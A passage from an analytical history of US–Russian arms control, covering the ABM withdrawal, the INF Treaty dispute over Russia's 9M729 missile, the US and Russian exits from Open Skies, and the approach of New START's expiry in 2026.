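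In early September 2001, Democrats on the Senate Armed Services Committee voted for a provision that would have required Congress to approve any test that broke the treaty. They dropped it after the 11 September attacks to avoid a partisan fight over defence.

### Notice and six months' wait

The American ambassador handed Russia the withdrawal notice at 4:30 a.m. Washington time on 13 December 2001, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan received theirs a few hours later. Some of Bush's officials had argued in the 1990s that the treaty had lapsed with the Soviet Union. One was Douglas Feith, by 2001 a senior Pentagon official, who had helped bring the lawsuit for the 40 members of Congress. Rumsfeld, now defense secretary again, told Feith that Bush would treat the treaty as binding and withdraw under its terms. This was simpler, and it spared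 Bush an argument with Moscow about whether other Soviet treaties had lapsed as well.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* reprints the notice. To meet the withdrawal clause's requirement of extraordinary events, the notice said that states and other groups had acquired or were seeking weapons of mass destruction, that some were ready to use them against the United States, and that several states were developing long-range missiles. The spread of missiles related to the treaty's subject matter, but September 11 was a weaker ground for withdrawal because the attackers used hijacked airliners, which no missile defence would have stopped. The notice did not accuse Russia of any violation and described relations with Moscow as cooperative.

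Members of Congress who opposed the withdrawal failed to stop it. Senator Russ Feingold tried in early June 2002 to open a Senate debate on the withdrawal and failed, according to The Nation's *Denied Permission to Sue, Feingold Still Pushes ABM Treaty Fight*. On 11 June, two days before the withdrawal took effect, Dennis Kucinich and 31 other members of the House sued President Bush, arguing from the supremacy clause that he needed the consent of Congress.

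Judge John Bates dismissed *Kucinich v. Bush* on 30 December 2002, more than six months after the treaty ended. He held that the members of Congress who had sued lacked standing, because the withdrawal had not injured them personally and they could not claim to represent Congress as a whole. The Arms Control Association reported that he also called the matter a political question, at least as long as Congress had not asserted itself. The members decided in January not to appeal. The provision that Democrats had dropped in September 2001 might have counted as such an assertion, though it would still have had to pass both houses and survive a veto.

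### Russia's reply and the Moscow Treaty

Putin called the decision "mistaken" but said it did not threaten Russia's security, because Russia had long been able to penetrate missile defences. His statement, attached to Lavrov's *Letter dated 13 December 2001* to the United Nations, also disclosed that Washington had repeatedly proposed a joint withdrawal and that he had refused. He warned against a "legal vacuum" and asked for a binding agreement to cut each side's long-range warheads to between 1,500 and 2,200. The White House the same day welcomed his statement that Russia's security was not threatened.

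Bush had already pledged to cut American forces to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads and saw no need for a long treaty. The Moscow Treaty, which he and Putin signed on 24 May 2002, gave Putin the legally binding agreement he wanted but left Bush almost complete freedom. It runs to fewer than 500 words. It required each country to be within Bush's range on 31 December 2012, the day it was due to expire, and set no intermediate targets. It relied on START I's inspections and did not require either side to destroy anything, so both could store the warheads they removed. Either could leave on three months' notice without citing an extraordinary event. The Senate consented to ratification by 95 votes to 0 in March 2003.

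On 14 June 2002, the day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II. That treaty had never entered into force, so the announcement ended no limit then in effect. But it released Russia from its promise to give up land-based missiles with multiple warheads, and the new Moscow Treaty did not ban these missiles.

### Obsolete, or a cause of later Russian weapons?

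Bush's officials predicted that Russia would accept the US withdrawal and that no arms race would follow. For more than a decade, the size of the two arsenals was consistent with that prediction, as both countries met the Moscow Treaty's limits and then the lower ones in New START. Rood kept a copy of a December 2001 *New York Times* editorial titled "An Invitation to an Arms Race" and joked that the invitation must have got lost in the mail. But Russia's ageing Soviet missiles were wearing out faster than it could afford to replace them, so its forces would probably have shrunk with or without American defences.

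Supporters of withdrawal also argue that the treaty's logic had failed much earlier. If a ban on defences removes the need for more missiles, Soviet forces should have levelled off after 1972, but they grew enormously. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) quotes a senior Soviet military official who thought the treaty had allowed "a considerably larger number" of offensive weapons, and an analyst who explained that Moscow could spend on missiles what it saved on defences. This is a serious objection to the claim that banning defences is enough to stop a build-up, but a weaker one to Johnson's argument that building them makes a build-up worse. The first SALT agreement put no limit on warheads, and the United States had begun fitting several to each missile before the treaty was signed, partly to get through Soviet defences.

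Critics of the exit expected Russia to build weapons that could defeat the new defences, and it did. In March 2018 Putin presented a heavy multiple-warhead missile, a gliding warhead that can manoeuvre, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo. He described them as an answer to the American withdrawal. The heavy missile, Sarmat, is a type that START II would have banned.

Putin had reasons to exaggerate the connection. He was speaking shortly before an election, and blaming Washington made an expensive programme look defensive. Soviet engineers had begun work on gliding warheads in the 1980s, while the treaty was still in force, in response to Reagan's missile defence plans. The American system is also far too small to stop a Russian attack with hundreds of warheads. It had 30 long-range interceptors ten years after the exit and later grew to 44.

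Russian planners, however, had to consider how large the system might become without a treaty to limit it. Bush's officials described it as protection against rogue states and small attacks, but in 2016 Congress removed the word "limited" from its 1999 missile defence policy. In January 2025 Trump ordered plans for a nationwide defence, with interceptors in space, against attacks from any adversary, including Russia and China.

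The officials who called the treaty obsolete were right that it prevented a useful defence against North Korea and about the number of Russian warheads in the years that followed. Their critics predicted more accurately what kinds of weapons Russia would build and how long American defences would stay limited. The end of the treaty probably strengthened the case in Moscow for weapons that some Russian designers already wanted, but it is impossible to say how many of these weapons Russia would have built anyway.

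## The end of the INF Treaty, 2014–2019

When Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that he would leave the INF Treaty, he accused Russia of breaking it, as Barack Obama's administration had in 2014. George W. Bush had made no such accusation when he left the ABM Treaty. Trump's second reason was that China had never been a party to the INF Treaty and was building missiles of the kind it banned.

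### A ban on missiles already in service

In the second half of the 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach most of Western Europe but not the United States. People asked whether an American president would retaliate if Moscow used it against a European ally, because the Soviet Union could then strike American cities.

NATO decided in December 1979 to put 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles in Western Europe while seeking a Soviet agreement on limits. Nearly 3 million people protested across Europe in October 1983. The first missiles arrived later that year.

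In 1981 Reagan proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give up all their intermediate-range missiles. Perkovich cites the proposal as an example of a hawkish administration pursuing arms control to win money for new weapons, and calls Gorbachev's eventual agreement surprising. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987.

The INF Treaty banned all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Missiles on ships and aircraft remained legal, even if they could hit the same targets. The U.S. State Department's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* records that the two sides eliminated 2,692 missiles, the last in May 1991. The Congressional Research Service put the Soviet share at 1,846, but its later catalogue gives about 1,750.

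### The inspections and their end in 2001

Inspectors counted the missiles at the start, watched crews destroy them and checked the bases that had closed. Each side could also make short-notice visits to sites named in the treaty, at first 20 a year, then 15, then 10. The Americans permanently monitored the gates of a plant in Votkinsk, because the plant made a permitted long-range missile with a stage that looked like part of a banned one. The Soviets did the same at Magna, Utah. The Federation of American Scientists counted 749 inspections by the Americans and 554 by the other side by June 1994.

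The right to inspect under the treaty ended on 31 May 2001, ten years after the eliminations, but the ban had no end date. Extending the inspections past 2001 would probably not have exposed the missile at the centre of the later dispute, because inspectors could visit only listed sites and the plant they monitored made ballistic missiles. The new weapon was a cruise missile from a different design bureau, Novator.

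The end of inspections probably harmed how the two governments handled disputes. Their consultative body, the Special Verification Commission, had spent much of its time on inspection procedures, and after 2000 it did not meet again until 2016. When the United States had a serious complaint, it could not send inspectors. Its evidence came from intelligence, and it was reluctant to show Russia how it had collected that evidence.

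### How Russia tested the 9M729

The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the farthest it could fly before running out of fuel. A cruise missile can turn in flight or come down early, so one short test proves little about its maximum range. The treaty also let both countries test missiles designed for launch from ships or aircraft on land, if they used a fixed launcher reserved for tests.

Russia exploited both points, according to Daniel Coats, Trump's director of national intelligence. His November 2018 statement, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*, describes two sets of tests of the 9M729 missile. Russia first fired it from a fixed launcher to a distance well over 500 kilometres, which would have been legal for a naval missile. It then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to a distance of less than 500 kilometres, which would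 have been legal for a short-range one. Together, the tests gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile with a banned range.

Russia began the tests in 2008, and American analysts needed years to connect them. Rose Gottemoeller, Obama's under secretary of state for arms control, told Congress that the United States initially had no reason to rule out a naval missile. The administration briefed Congress late in 2011, raised the matter with Russia in May 2013 and told NATO in January 2014. In July 2014 it published its finding that Russia had violated the treaty.

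Two Republican senators, Roger Wicker and Kelly Ayotte, asked whether officials had kept quiet to protect New START while the Senate was debating it. The difficulty of the analysis reasonably explains the delay until 2011, but it explains less well why Washington took another year and a half to confront Moscow. The senators' suspicion doesn't explain that second delay, because the Senate had already approved New START.

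Russia denied the violation and complained that Washington gave no details. American officials said they had given Russia the names of the companies involved and the coordinates of the tests. On 29 November 2017 Christopher Ford, a National Security Council official, publicly identified the missile as the 9M729, as CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty* reported. Russia then acknowledged that the missile existed but said it could not fly far enough to break the treaty. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that a test at maximum range in September 2017 had covered less than 480 kilometres.

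In January 2019 the Russian military showed the missile's canister to foreign attachés and the press. It said the missile was longer than a similar one the treaty allowed only because it had a larger warhead and guidance system. American and NATO officials did not attend, and they could not have determined the missile's range by looking at a canister.

Russia almost certainly broke the treaty. Two US administrations of different parties found that Russia had violated it, and the NATO allies eventually endorsed that finding. Ryabkov's figure also did not explain the earlier, longer flights from the fixed launcher. The public evidence is thinner than in the Krasnoyarsk case, where satellites could photograph the radar, because the United States has not released its flight data.

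### Russia's counter-charges

Russia replied with three accusations of its own, the most serious about missile defence sites in Romania and Poland. The United States planned to put interceptors there in the Mk-41, a launcher that American warships use for both interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles. Russia argued that the sites could therefore launch banned missiles. NTI's *US Russia Arms Control in Peril* (2019) dates this charge to 28 July 2014, the same month as the American finding. The Romanian site began operating in May 2016.

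The United States replied that the treaty restricted launchers for *ground-launched* cruise missiles, and that the Mk-41 had never fired one. This argument fits the treaty's wording. The United States also said that the land-based version lacked the software and equipment to launch a Tomahawk, which was harder for Russia to check because software can't be seen from outside. Other arms control agreements required visible differences between similar systems with different purposes, but the INF Treaty did not.

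Russia also said that armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that flies by aerodynamic lift. This claim has some basis in a literal reading. The Americans replied that a drone releases its weapon and returns, whereas a missile is destroyed in the attack. Russia's third charge was that target missiles in American defence tests were really intermediate-range missiles. However, these carried no warheads, and the treaty allowed old rocket stages to be used for research.

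Coats called the Russian accusations false. The Congressional Research Service's analysis also supports the American reading of the treaty, but suggests that Washington might have gained politically by doing more to reassure Russia about the launchers.

The Special Verification Commission made no progress on either side's complaints. The United States convened it in Geneva in November 2016, with Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also attending, and again in December 2017. Such a body can settle what a rule means or how to carry it out, but here the parties disagreed about whether the long flights had happened. Settling that would have required Russia to hand over its test data or the United States to reveal more of its intelligence.

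In a last attempt to save the treaty on 15 January 2019, Russian diplomats reportedly offered to display the 9M729 if the Americans would demonstrate that the Mk-41 launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The Americans insisted that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and the supporting equipment. Andrea Thompson, the State Department's chief negotiator, said an inspection could not confirm the missile's range. She was right, but the exchange could still have dealt with Russia's complaint about the launchers in Romania.

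### Obama's pressure and Trump's exit

Obama kept the United States in the treaty and tried to bring Russia back into compliance. He wrote to Putin in July 2014, and American officials began to study military responses. Some Republicans wanted sanctions and a tougher military response, but Stephen Rademaker, an arms control official under George W. Bush, told the House Armed Services Committee that leaving the treaty would reward Russia, which seemed to want to escape it. He thought Moscow alone should bear the political consequences of ending the agreement.

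In December 2015 Gottemoeller argued that exposing the missile had kept Russia from deploying it. Russia apparently deployed it a year later, so Obama's approach may have delayed deployment but did not restore compliance. Moscow also had less reason to give up the missile because a senior Pentagon official had told Congress that the United States would make some of its new military investments whatever Russia decided.

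The Trump administration spent most of 2017 reviewing the treaty and at first decided to keep it. On 8 December, the thirtieth anniversary of the signing, it announced a plan to put more pressure on Russia than Obama had. The Pentagon would begin research on a conventional ground-launched missile, which was legal as long as nobody flight-tested it, and the government would take economic measures against organisations that worked on the 9M729. Washington promised to stop both if Russia complied. The plan drew on the experience of the 1980s, when Moscow accepted a ban only after the United States had deployed missiles in Europe.

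Ten months later Trump abandoned the plan. The pressure had hardly begun, because the American missile was still at an early stage and no ally had agreed to host it. In the 1980s the Soviet Union had accepted a ban only four years after the first deployments. Trump also had a new national security adviser, John Bolton, who had earlier urged the United States to treat Russia's breach as an opportunity to leave. Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty, and Bolton took the message to Moscow three days later.

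The European allies accepted the American accusation but were much less keen on US withdrawal from the treaty. In early October 2018, NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, still said only that a violation was the "most plausible assessment". On 4 December the alliance's foreign ministers declared that Russia had broken the treaty, and the same day Secretary of State Mike Pompeo gave Moscow 60 days to comply.

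When the 60-day deadline for Russia to comply ran out in February 2019, the United States suspended the treaty and gave notice of withdrawal. The White House cited nearly six years of diplomacy and more than 30 meetings. NATO said Russia would bear sole responsibility for the treaty's end. Germany's foreign minister, Heiko Maas, had still wanted Russia to destroy the missile so that the treaty could continue. In June, NATO's defence ministers said they did not intend to deploy new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe. The treaty ended on 2 August.

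### Russia's violation and China's missiles

Trump's officials have tended to blame Russia alone. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, writes that Moscow's violation led Trump to withdraw. He was a senior Pentagon policy official at the time, so he knew the decision well but also had an interest in defending it.

The violation explains why two administrations spent years confronting Russia and why NATO publicly sided with the United States. It also gave the United States a legal basis for suspending the treaty, which Congress endorsed in its defence act for 2019. But it does not explain the timing of the withdrawal, since Washington had found Russia in violation in 2014 and had known about the deployment since at least early 2017. It also does not show why the United States should leave, because leaving also freed Russia to build the missiles openly.

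Supporters of withdrawal wanted to respond to China's missiles by putting American land-based missiles in places such as Japan, the Philippines and northern Australia. They argued that American ships already had many other tasks and that China could attack the air bases in the region. Opponents replied that ships and aircraft could cover the same Chinese targets without breaking the treaty, and that Asian governments might refuse to host the missiles. Three days after the US exit, South Korea's defence ministry said it had no plan to host them (Arms Control Association, 2019).

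Russia had a similar complaint about third countries. In 2007 its defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, told his American counterpart, Robert Gates, that Russia wanted to leave the treaty to counter Iran, Pakistan and China. At the United Nations that year, Russia proposed opening the ban to every country with such missiles. The United States supported the idea, but no other country joined. Perkovich suggests that a changed military balance may have prompted Russia to cheat, although he calls secret violations inherently illegitimate. Russia could have used the withdrawal clause, but cheating kept the United States bound while Russia built its own missile.

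China's build-up, like Russia's violation, was well under way when Obama chose to stay in the treaty, so neither explains the timing of the withdrawal well. The two reasons probably worked together. Bolton had complained for years that China and others faced no limits, and Russia's breach let Trump act on that view without persuading European allies to give up a working treaty.

It is less clear whether Trump would have stayed in the treaty if Russia had destroyed the 9M729. His 2017 plan and Pompeo's offer of 60 days both implied that he would. But when Trump announced the withdrawal, he said the United States would have to develop such missiles because Russia and China were doing so, which suggests he would have left anyway.

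### New missiles and the end of Russia's moratorium

The Pentagon announced in March 2019 that it would test a ground-launched cruise missile as soon as the treaty ended. On 18 August, sixteen days after the exit, it fired one from a Mk-41 launcher on a trailer. American officials said the launcher differed from the system in Romania, but the test showed that a Mk-41 could launch a cruise missile from land, the capability Russia had complained about. The US Army went on to develop Typhon, a mobile launcher for Tomahawks, and Dark Eagle, a hypersonic missile. It took Typhon to the Philippines in 2024.

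In 2019 Putin offered a moratorium under which Russia would not deploy intermediate-range missiles in any region until American ones appeared there. The offer had little appeal for NATO, which believed that Russia had already deployed several battalions of the 9M729. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* quotes another version, which Russia proposed in December 2021. That version would have barred both countries from putting such missiles abroad, or at home within range of the other's territory. The same limits would have affected the two countries differently, because a missile in western Russia can hit Berlin but cannot reach the United States. Russia could have kept missiles aimed at Europe while the United States could have put none there, much as in the days of the SS-20.

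In the summer of 2024 the United States announced "episodic deployments" of long-range weapons in Germany, and Putin threatened to drop the moratorium in response, according to Meduza's *Russia ends unilateral moratorium on deploying intermediate- and shorter-range missiles* (2025). Russia dropped it on 4 August 2025. Its foreign ministry cited American plans to put Typhon and Dark Eagle missile systems in Germany from 2026, Millennium Post's *Russia says it no longer will abide by its self-imposed moratorium* (2025) reported.

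By then Russia had already fired an intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine from Kapustin Yar, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia lifts moratorium on deployment of intermediate and shorter range missiles* (2025). Russia had tested the 9M729 at the same site.

The INF Treaty might not have stopped the Oreshnik, a missile the Pentagon said was based on the RS-26. Russia flew the RS-26 about 5,800 kilometres in 2012 and then twice over only 2,050 kilometres. The treaty classed a new ballistic missile by its longest test flight, so the longer flight put the RS-26 outside the ban. American senators had worried about this loophole in 1988. The State Department assured them that a missile could still count as intermediate-range if its shorter flights used a different configuration, such as more warheads, but did not say whether Moscow agreed.

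In December 2025 President Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus said that Oreshnik missiles had arrived in his country, which borders three NATO members. It is unclear whether any of the American missiles planned for Germany had arrived by late 2026.

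## The end of the Open Skies Treaty, 2020–2021

Trump gave notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty on 22 May 2020, less than a year after the INF Treaty ended. Unlike the ABM and INF treaties, which banned weapons that the presidents who left them wanted to build, the Open Skies Treaty banned no weapons. It is the only one of the communication and conduct agreements that a president has formally left, so it is the best evidence that an agreement can fail even if it doesn't limit anyone's forces.

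Dwight Eisenhower proposed mutual observation flights in 1955, before either side had satellites, and the Soviet Union rejected the idea as espionage. George H. W. Bush revived it in May 1989. By then both countries could photograph each other from space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021), and the flights were mainly a way to build trust in Europe. The United States, Canada and 22 European countries signed the treaty in Helsinki on 24 March 1992.

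The Senate consented to the treaty in August 1993 with little enthusiasm. Its Foreign Relations Committee expected the treaty to be "of marginal direct benefit to the United States", a judgement that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel quoted in *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020). The treaty took effect only on 1 January 2002, because every country with a quota of eight or more flights, including Russia and Ukraine, had to ratify it first. It eventually had 34 members.

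### One flight, from notice to photographs

Each member had to accept a set number of flights a year and could conduct no more than that number itself. The treaty text, in the Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002), sets the number at 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, 12 for Germany and 2 for Portugal. No country could conduct more than half of the flights another had to accept. Spain, for example, had to accept four, so no single country could fly over it more than twice a year, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. In the first distribution, the United States received eight flights over Russia and Belarus, which together received four over the United States.

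The treaty allows still cameras, video cameras, infrared scanners and radar. All these sensors must be commercially available to every member, and their resolution is capped. The still cameras, for example, may not distinguish objects less than 30 centimetres apart. Aircraft may not carry equipment to intercept electronic signals.

Before an American crew could photograph bases in western Russia, the United States had to give Russia and all the other treaty members at least 72 hours' notice of when and where the aircraft would land and who would be on board. Russia had to acknowledge the notice within 24 hours and could insist on supplying the aircraft. If the Americans brought their own, Russian inspectors examined it on arrival and checked that the sensors were still covered. The covers could be removed only from outside the aircraft, so the crew could not take pictures on the way in.

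The Americans then handed over a plan of their route. Russia had four hours to accept it or propose changes, for example because of bad weather, but the changes could not put any place off limits. The flight normally started at least 24 hours after the crew submitted the plan. A flight from Kubinka, an airfield near Moscow, could cover up to 5,000 kilometres, but the aircraft could not circle over one spot or cross its own track. At least two Russian monitors and an interpreter flew with the Americans, plus another monitor for each sensor operator's station. The host country had several days to hide something or suspend an exercise, but it could not move fixed sites such as air bases and missile fields.

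The crew could not transmit pictures in flight. Under the original rules, both sides watched the film being sealed in containers and could monitor its development. Russia received a copy. All the other members received a report of the flight within seven days and could buy copies of the images. Members had flown 1,500 such missions by October 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service. The United States had flown over Russia nearly three times as often as Russia had flown over the United States.

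### Reasons to leave and reasons to stay

Secretary of State Mike Pompeo and Defense Secretary Mark Esper set out the administration's case in a letter to Congress, which the Office of Legal Counsel summarises. They wrote that Russia had violated the treaty regularly since at least 2011. It had limited flights over Kaliningrad, the heavily armed Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres. In September 2019 it had refused to allow a flight over a military exercise. It had also kept aircraft at least 10 kilometres from its border with South Ossetia and Abkhazia, two breakaway regions of Georgia.

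Russia based the Georgian restriction on a treaty rule that keeps flights at least 10 kilometres from the border of any non-member country. Georgia is a member, but Russia had recognised the two regions as independent states in 2008 and therefore applied the rule to them. Any government that accepted the restriction would seem to accept their independence. Pompeo and Esper called this "expansionist propaganda" and made the same complaint about a refuelling airfield that Russia had designated in occupied Crimea.

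Their other main argument was that the United States learned nothing useful from its flights, while Russia used its own to collect information for targeting critical infrastructure. American commanders had made similar claims for years. In 2015 the head of US Strategic Command called the treaty a critical part of Russia's ability to gather intelligence on the United States, and in 2017 General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, found it "compelling" that Russia benefited more.

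The complaint about compliance was sound, but the violations were modest. Most of Russia remained open, and the members had settled some earlier disputes in the Open Skies Consultative Commission. The intelligence argument is harder to accept because Russian cameras had to stay within the treaty's limits and were less precise than those on commercial satellites. Reif and Bugos (2021), in *U.S. Open Skies Aircraft Destined for Scrapyard*, note that while Pompeo warned about Russian spying, another administration official dismissed the treaty's technology and aircraft as outdated. Both could be right if Russia's satellites were poor enough for old-fashioned photographs to help, as some intelligence officials believed.

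The American aircraft were old, and this was a real problem. The Air Force had two, both Boeing OC-135Bs based in Nebraska. It spent $41.5 million in fiscal year 2020 to replace their film cameras with digital ones, but the administration requested no money for flights for fiscal year 2021. Some of the treaty's Republican supporters, including Senator Deb Fischer and Representative Don Bacon, were from Nebraska.

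Supporters defended the treaty mainly for its value to US allies. Most members have no observation satellites, and former Secretary of State George Shultz called the flights their "only means" of obtaining timely overhead pictures. Pompeo and Esper partly conceded this by promising to help provide images to fill the gap that the American exit would leave. Members could also arrange extra flights in a crisis. Ukraine invited such flights in 2014 to monitor activity along its border with Russia. After Russia later attacked Ukrainian naval vessels in the Black Sea, six countries, including the United States, flew over eastern Ukraine (Rammer 2021, *Russia Officially Leaves Open Skies Treaty*).

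Governments can also share pictures from these flights more easily than spy satellite photographs. Publishing a satellite photograph reveals how much detail the satellite can capture, whereas everyone already knows how good an Open Skies camera is, and the country in the picture has its own copy. This makes the images useful for persuading allies or confronting Moscow, although the treaty restricts their use to its own purposes and does not specify how freely a government may publish them.

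Alexander Graef, a researcher in Hamburg, said in the Arms Control Association's *Members Discuss Open Skies Treaty After Russia Withdraws* that no amount of satellite technology could replace contact between armed forces. The Moscow Times (2021) reported that he and a colleague had earlier pointed out that, unusually, both sides sat together in one aircraft.

These benefits were spread across Europe, and Americans received them mostly indirectly. That helps explain why Open Skies was easier to attack than the hotline or the launch notices, which also protect the sender. A country that lets a rival photograph its bases may reassure that rival, but its main benefit is the right to take photographs in return, and the United States had better ones from satellites. Critics in Congress could also point to Russian military aircraft flying over American territory, which was far more provocative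 than a hotline. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, called the missions "Russian spy flights".

### The 120-day law

Members of Congress expected the withdrawal and tried to delay it. In 2019 the House of Representatives passed a defence bill that would have barred the Pentagon from spending money on leaving the treaty unless the secretaries of state and defense certified either that Russia was in material breach and every other member agreed, or that leaving was in the country's best interests and they had consulted the other members. The Justice Department objected that this would intrude on the president's power to withdraw.

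Congress settled on a weaker rule in the defence act for 2020. The two secretaries had to tell congressional committees that withdrawal was in the national interest and that they had consulted the treaty's other members. They had to do this at least 120 days before the president notified those members of the withdrawal. Trump signed the act in December 2019 but said in a signing statement that he would follow the rule only where this was "feasible" and consistent with his own powers.

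On 22 May 2020 the secretaries told Congress about the decision and made the required statements, and the administration gave formal notice to the other members the same day. The treaty requires six months' notice but, unlike the standard withdrawal clause in arms control treaties, does not require a member to cite extraordinary events or give any other reason. The withdrawal took effect on 22 November.

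Because Trump did not wait the 120 days, the withdrawal took effect while he was still president. If he had waited, he could not have given notice until 19 September, and the United States would have remained a member until at least 19 March 2021. Joe Biden, who had criticised the exit, took office on 20 January and would have had two months to try to revoke the notice. Pompeo and Esper told Congress that Trump considered the delay contrary to national security. But by their own account Russia had been violating the treaty since 2011, so it is hard to see what four more months would have changed. The November election is a more likely reason for the hurry.

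The Office of Legal Counsel had told the White House before the notice went out that the law was unconstitutional, and it wrote up its reasoning in September. It argued that only the president can carry out treaties and speak to foreign governments. Because a country leaves a treaty by notifying other governments, it reasoned, only the president can decide whether and when to leave. The opinion relied heavily on *Zivotofsky v. Kerry*, a 2015 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that let Americans born in Jerusalem have "Israel" listed as their birthplace in their passports. The Court held that only the president may recognise foreign states and that Congress could not make him contradict himself.

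The Congressional Research Service's *OLC* (2021) explains the weak points in the comparison with *Zivotofsky*. In that case the government also claimed an exclusive power over diplomatic relations in general, which the court declined to recognize. A law that delays a president's message does not force him to contradict it. Historical practice is also mixed. A 1986 act, passed over Reagan's veto, required the secretary of state to end an aviation agreement with South Africa, and he did so despite constitutional objections. No court has held that Congress has no power over treaty withdrawal.

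No court ruled on the Open Skies law either. After the United States had left, Congress complained in its next defence act, which it passed over Trump's veto on 1 January 2021, that the administration had not given the required notice. The act required the incoming administration to report by March on how it would replace the intelligence and military contacts the country had lost, but did not require it to rejoin the treaty. The Justice Department's opinion stands unless a later administration rescinds it, though the 2023 NATO law is in tension with it, according to the Congressional Research Service.

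### Why Biden did not return

In May 2020 Biden had condemned Trump's decision and warned that it would raise the risk of miscalculation and conflict. Once he was president, ratifying the treaty again in the usual way would have required two thirds of the Senate. Democrats and their allies held 50 of its 100 seats, so with every senator voting he would have needed 17 Republicans.

Supporters of the treaty looked for ways around this vote. Rademaker (2021), the former official who had argued in 2014 against leaving the INF Treaty, examined four of them in *Are There Shortcuts for the U.S. to Rejoin the Open Skies Treaty?* and found problems with each.

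Some lawyers proposed that Biden rejoin the treaty using the Senate's 1993 consent, which had no expiry date. Presidents have sometimes waited years to use such consent. Nixon, for instance, ratified a convention on diplomatic relations in 1972, seven years after the Senate approved it. But no president had used the same consent twice. Rademaker pointed out that on this theory a president could also revive the defence treaty with Taiwan that Carter ended, committing the country to a possible war with China without anyone's approval. He also asked whether a president could reappoint a former cabinet member based on an old confirmation vote. These are strong objections, and they gave senators as much reason to worry whether or not they liked Open Skies.

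Nothing in the Constitution prevented Congress from authorising a return by ordinary statute instead, as it had approved the SALT I Interim Agreement. But Senate rules require 60 votes for most bills, so Biden would still have needed 10 Republicans. Senators of both parties also dislike sharing their treaty power with the House. In 1997 the House passed a bill to approve changes to a treaty on conventional forces in Europe, but the Senate ignored it and approved the changes by its own two-thirds procedure.

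A third possibility was for Biden to declare Trump's notice void because Trump had ignored the 120-day law. Biden would have had to reject the Justice Department's opinion and accept that Congress can restrict a president's withdrawal from a treaty, which few presidents would want to concede. Even then, it might not have worked, because other governments normally accept a notice of withdrawal without checking whether it complied with American law.

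The last idea was for the remaining members to agree that they had "stopped the clock" on 22 November, and so treat the United States as if it had never left. The European Leadership Network's *Open Skies* (2020) suggested that the new Congress could help by passing a resolution affirming American membership. But Russia, one of the remaining members, made clear in December 2020 that it would accept no special procedure to ease an American return. Russia may also have been able to veto an ordinary application, because the consultative commission decides on new members by consensus and one objection blocks a decision. The treaty does not specify whether this rule applies to a founding member that has left.

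Biden nominated several of the treaty's advocates to senior State Department posts, and his administration spent four months reviewing whether to rejoin. On 31 March 2021 the State Department told allies in a diplomatic note that rejoining a treaty Russia was still violating would "send the wrong message". In the same note, it conceded that the violations were less serious than Russia's breach of the INF Treaty. Days later the Air Force confirmed that it was retiring both observation aircraft. The White House called this a separate decision about old equipment. Reif and Bugos point out that American crews could still have flown on allies' aircraft.

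On 27 May Deputy Secretary of State Wendy Sherman told Russia that the United States would not rejoin the treaty. The State Department blamed Russia's failure to return to compliance and, in a statement quoted by RFE/RL (2021), its recent conduct towards Ukraine.

Russia's restrictions cannot fully explain Biden's decision not to rejoin. They were much the same in May 2020, when he thought the United States should stay in despite them. By the time he took office, however, the country had left. If it had still been a member, he could have kept it in by doing nothing. Trump had been able to withdraw by giving six months' notice, but rejoining would have required Biden to fight the Senate or defend a doubtful legal theory and then deal with Moscow's conditions, all for a treaty of modest value to the United States.

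### How Russia left

After the American exit, Russia could no longer fly over the United States, but America's allies could still fly over Russia, and Moscow assumed that they would pass the pictures on to Washington. According to Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov responded in November 2020 by asking the other members for written guarantees that they would not give data on Russia to Washington or close off American bases in Europe to Russian flights.

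Neither request was outlandish, since the treaty entitles only members to copies of the images and already opens all of a member's territory, including any foreign bases there. But Russia left little room for agreement. It submitted a draft decision for the commission to discuss in January, then on 22 December demanded that the other members accept it in legally binding form before the new year. Sixteen European states refused on 30 December but offered to keep talking in the commission. On 15 January 2021 Russia announced that it would begin the procedures for leaving. The ten-day deadline over Christmas suggests that Moscow either expected a refusal or wanted one. Rose Gottemoeller, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Russia May Leave Open Skies Treaty*, thought that the Russians wanted to show they "won't be pushed around".

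For some months Russia said it would reconsider if the United States returned. It turned down a French request for a flight, officially because of the coronavirus pandemic. Putin sent a withdrawal bill to parliament in May, and the lower house had already passed it unanimously when Sherman delivered the American decision. Putin signed the law on 7 June. Russia gave notice on 18 June and left the treaty on 18 December 2021, about two months before it invaded Ukraine.

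The treaty remains in force without the United States and Russia. The OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission* lists 32 members, including Belarus, which the Russian foreign ministry had expected to leave as well. But almost a third of all flights had gone over Russia and Belarus, and NATO members do not fly over one another, so most of the remaining countries have few places left they would want to observe. At the end of 2021 they had still not agreed how to divide the 2022 flights. It is unclear how many flights they have made since.

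## New START and its expiry, 2010–2026

New START survived three changes of US president, and no president withdrew from it. It expired on 5 February 2026, a year into Trump's second term, because its one permitted extension had run out. By then Russia had been refusing inspections for three and a half years and both governments had stopped exchanging most of their data, leaving little of the treaty in operation except its numerical limits.

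### How the treaty counted weapons

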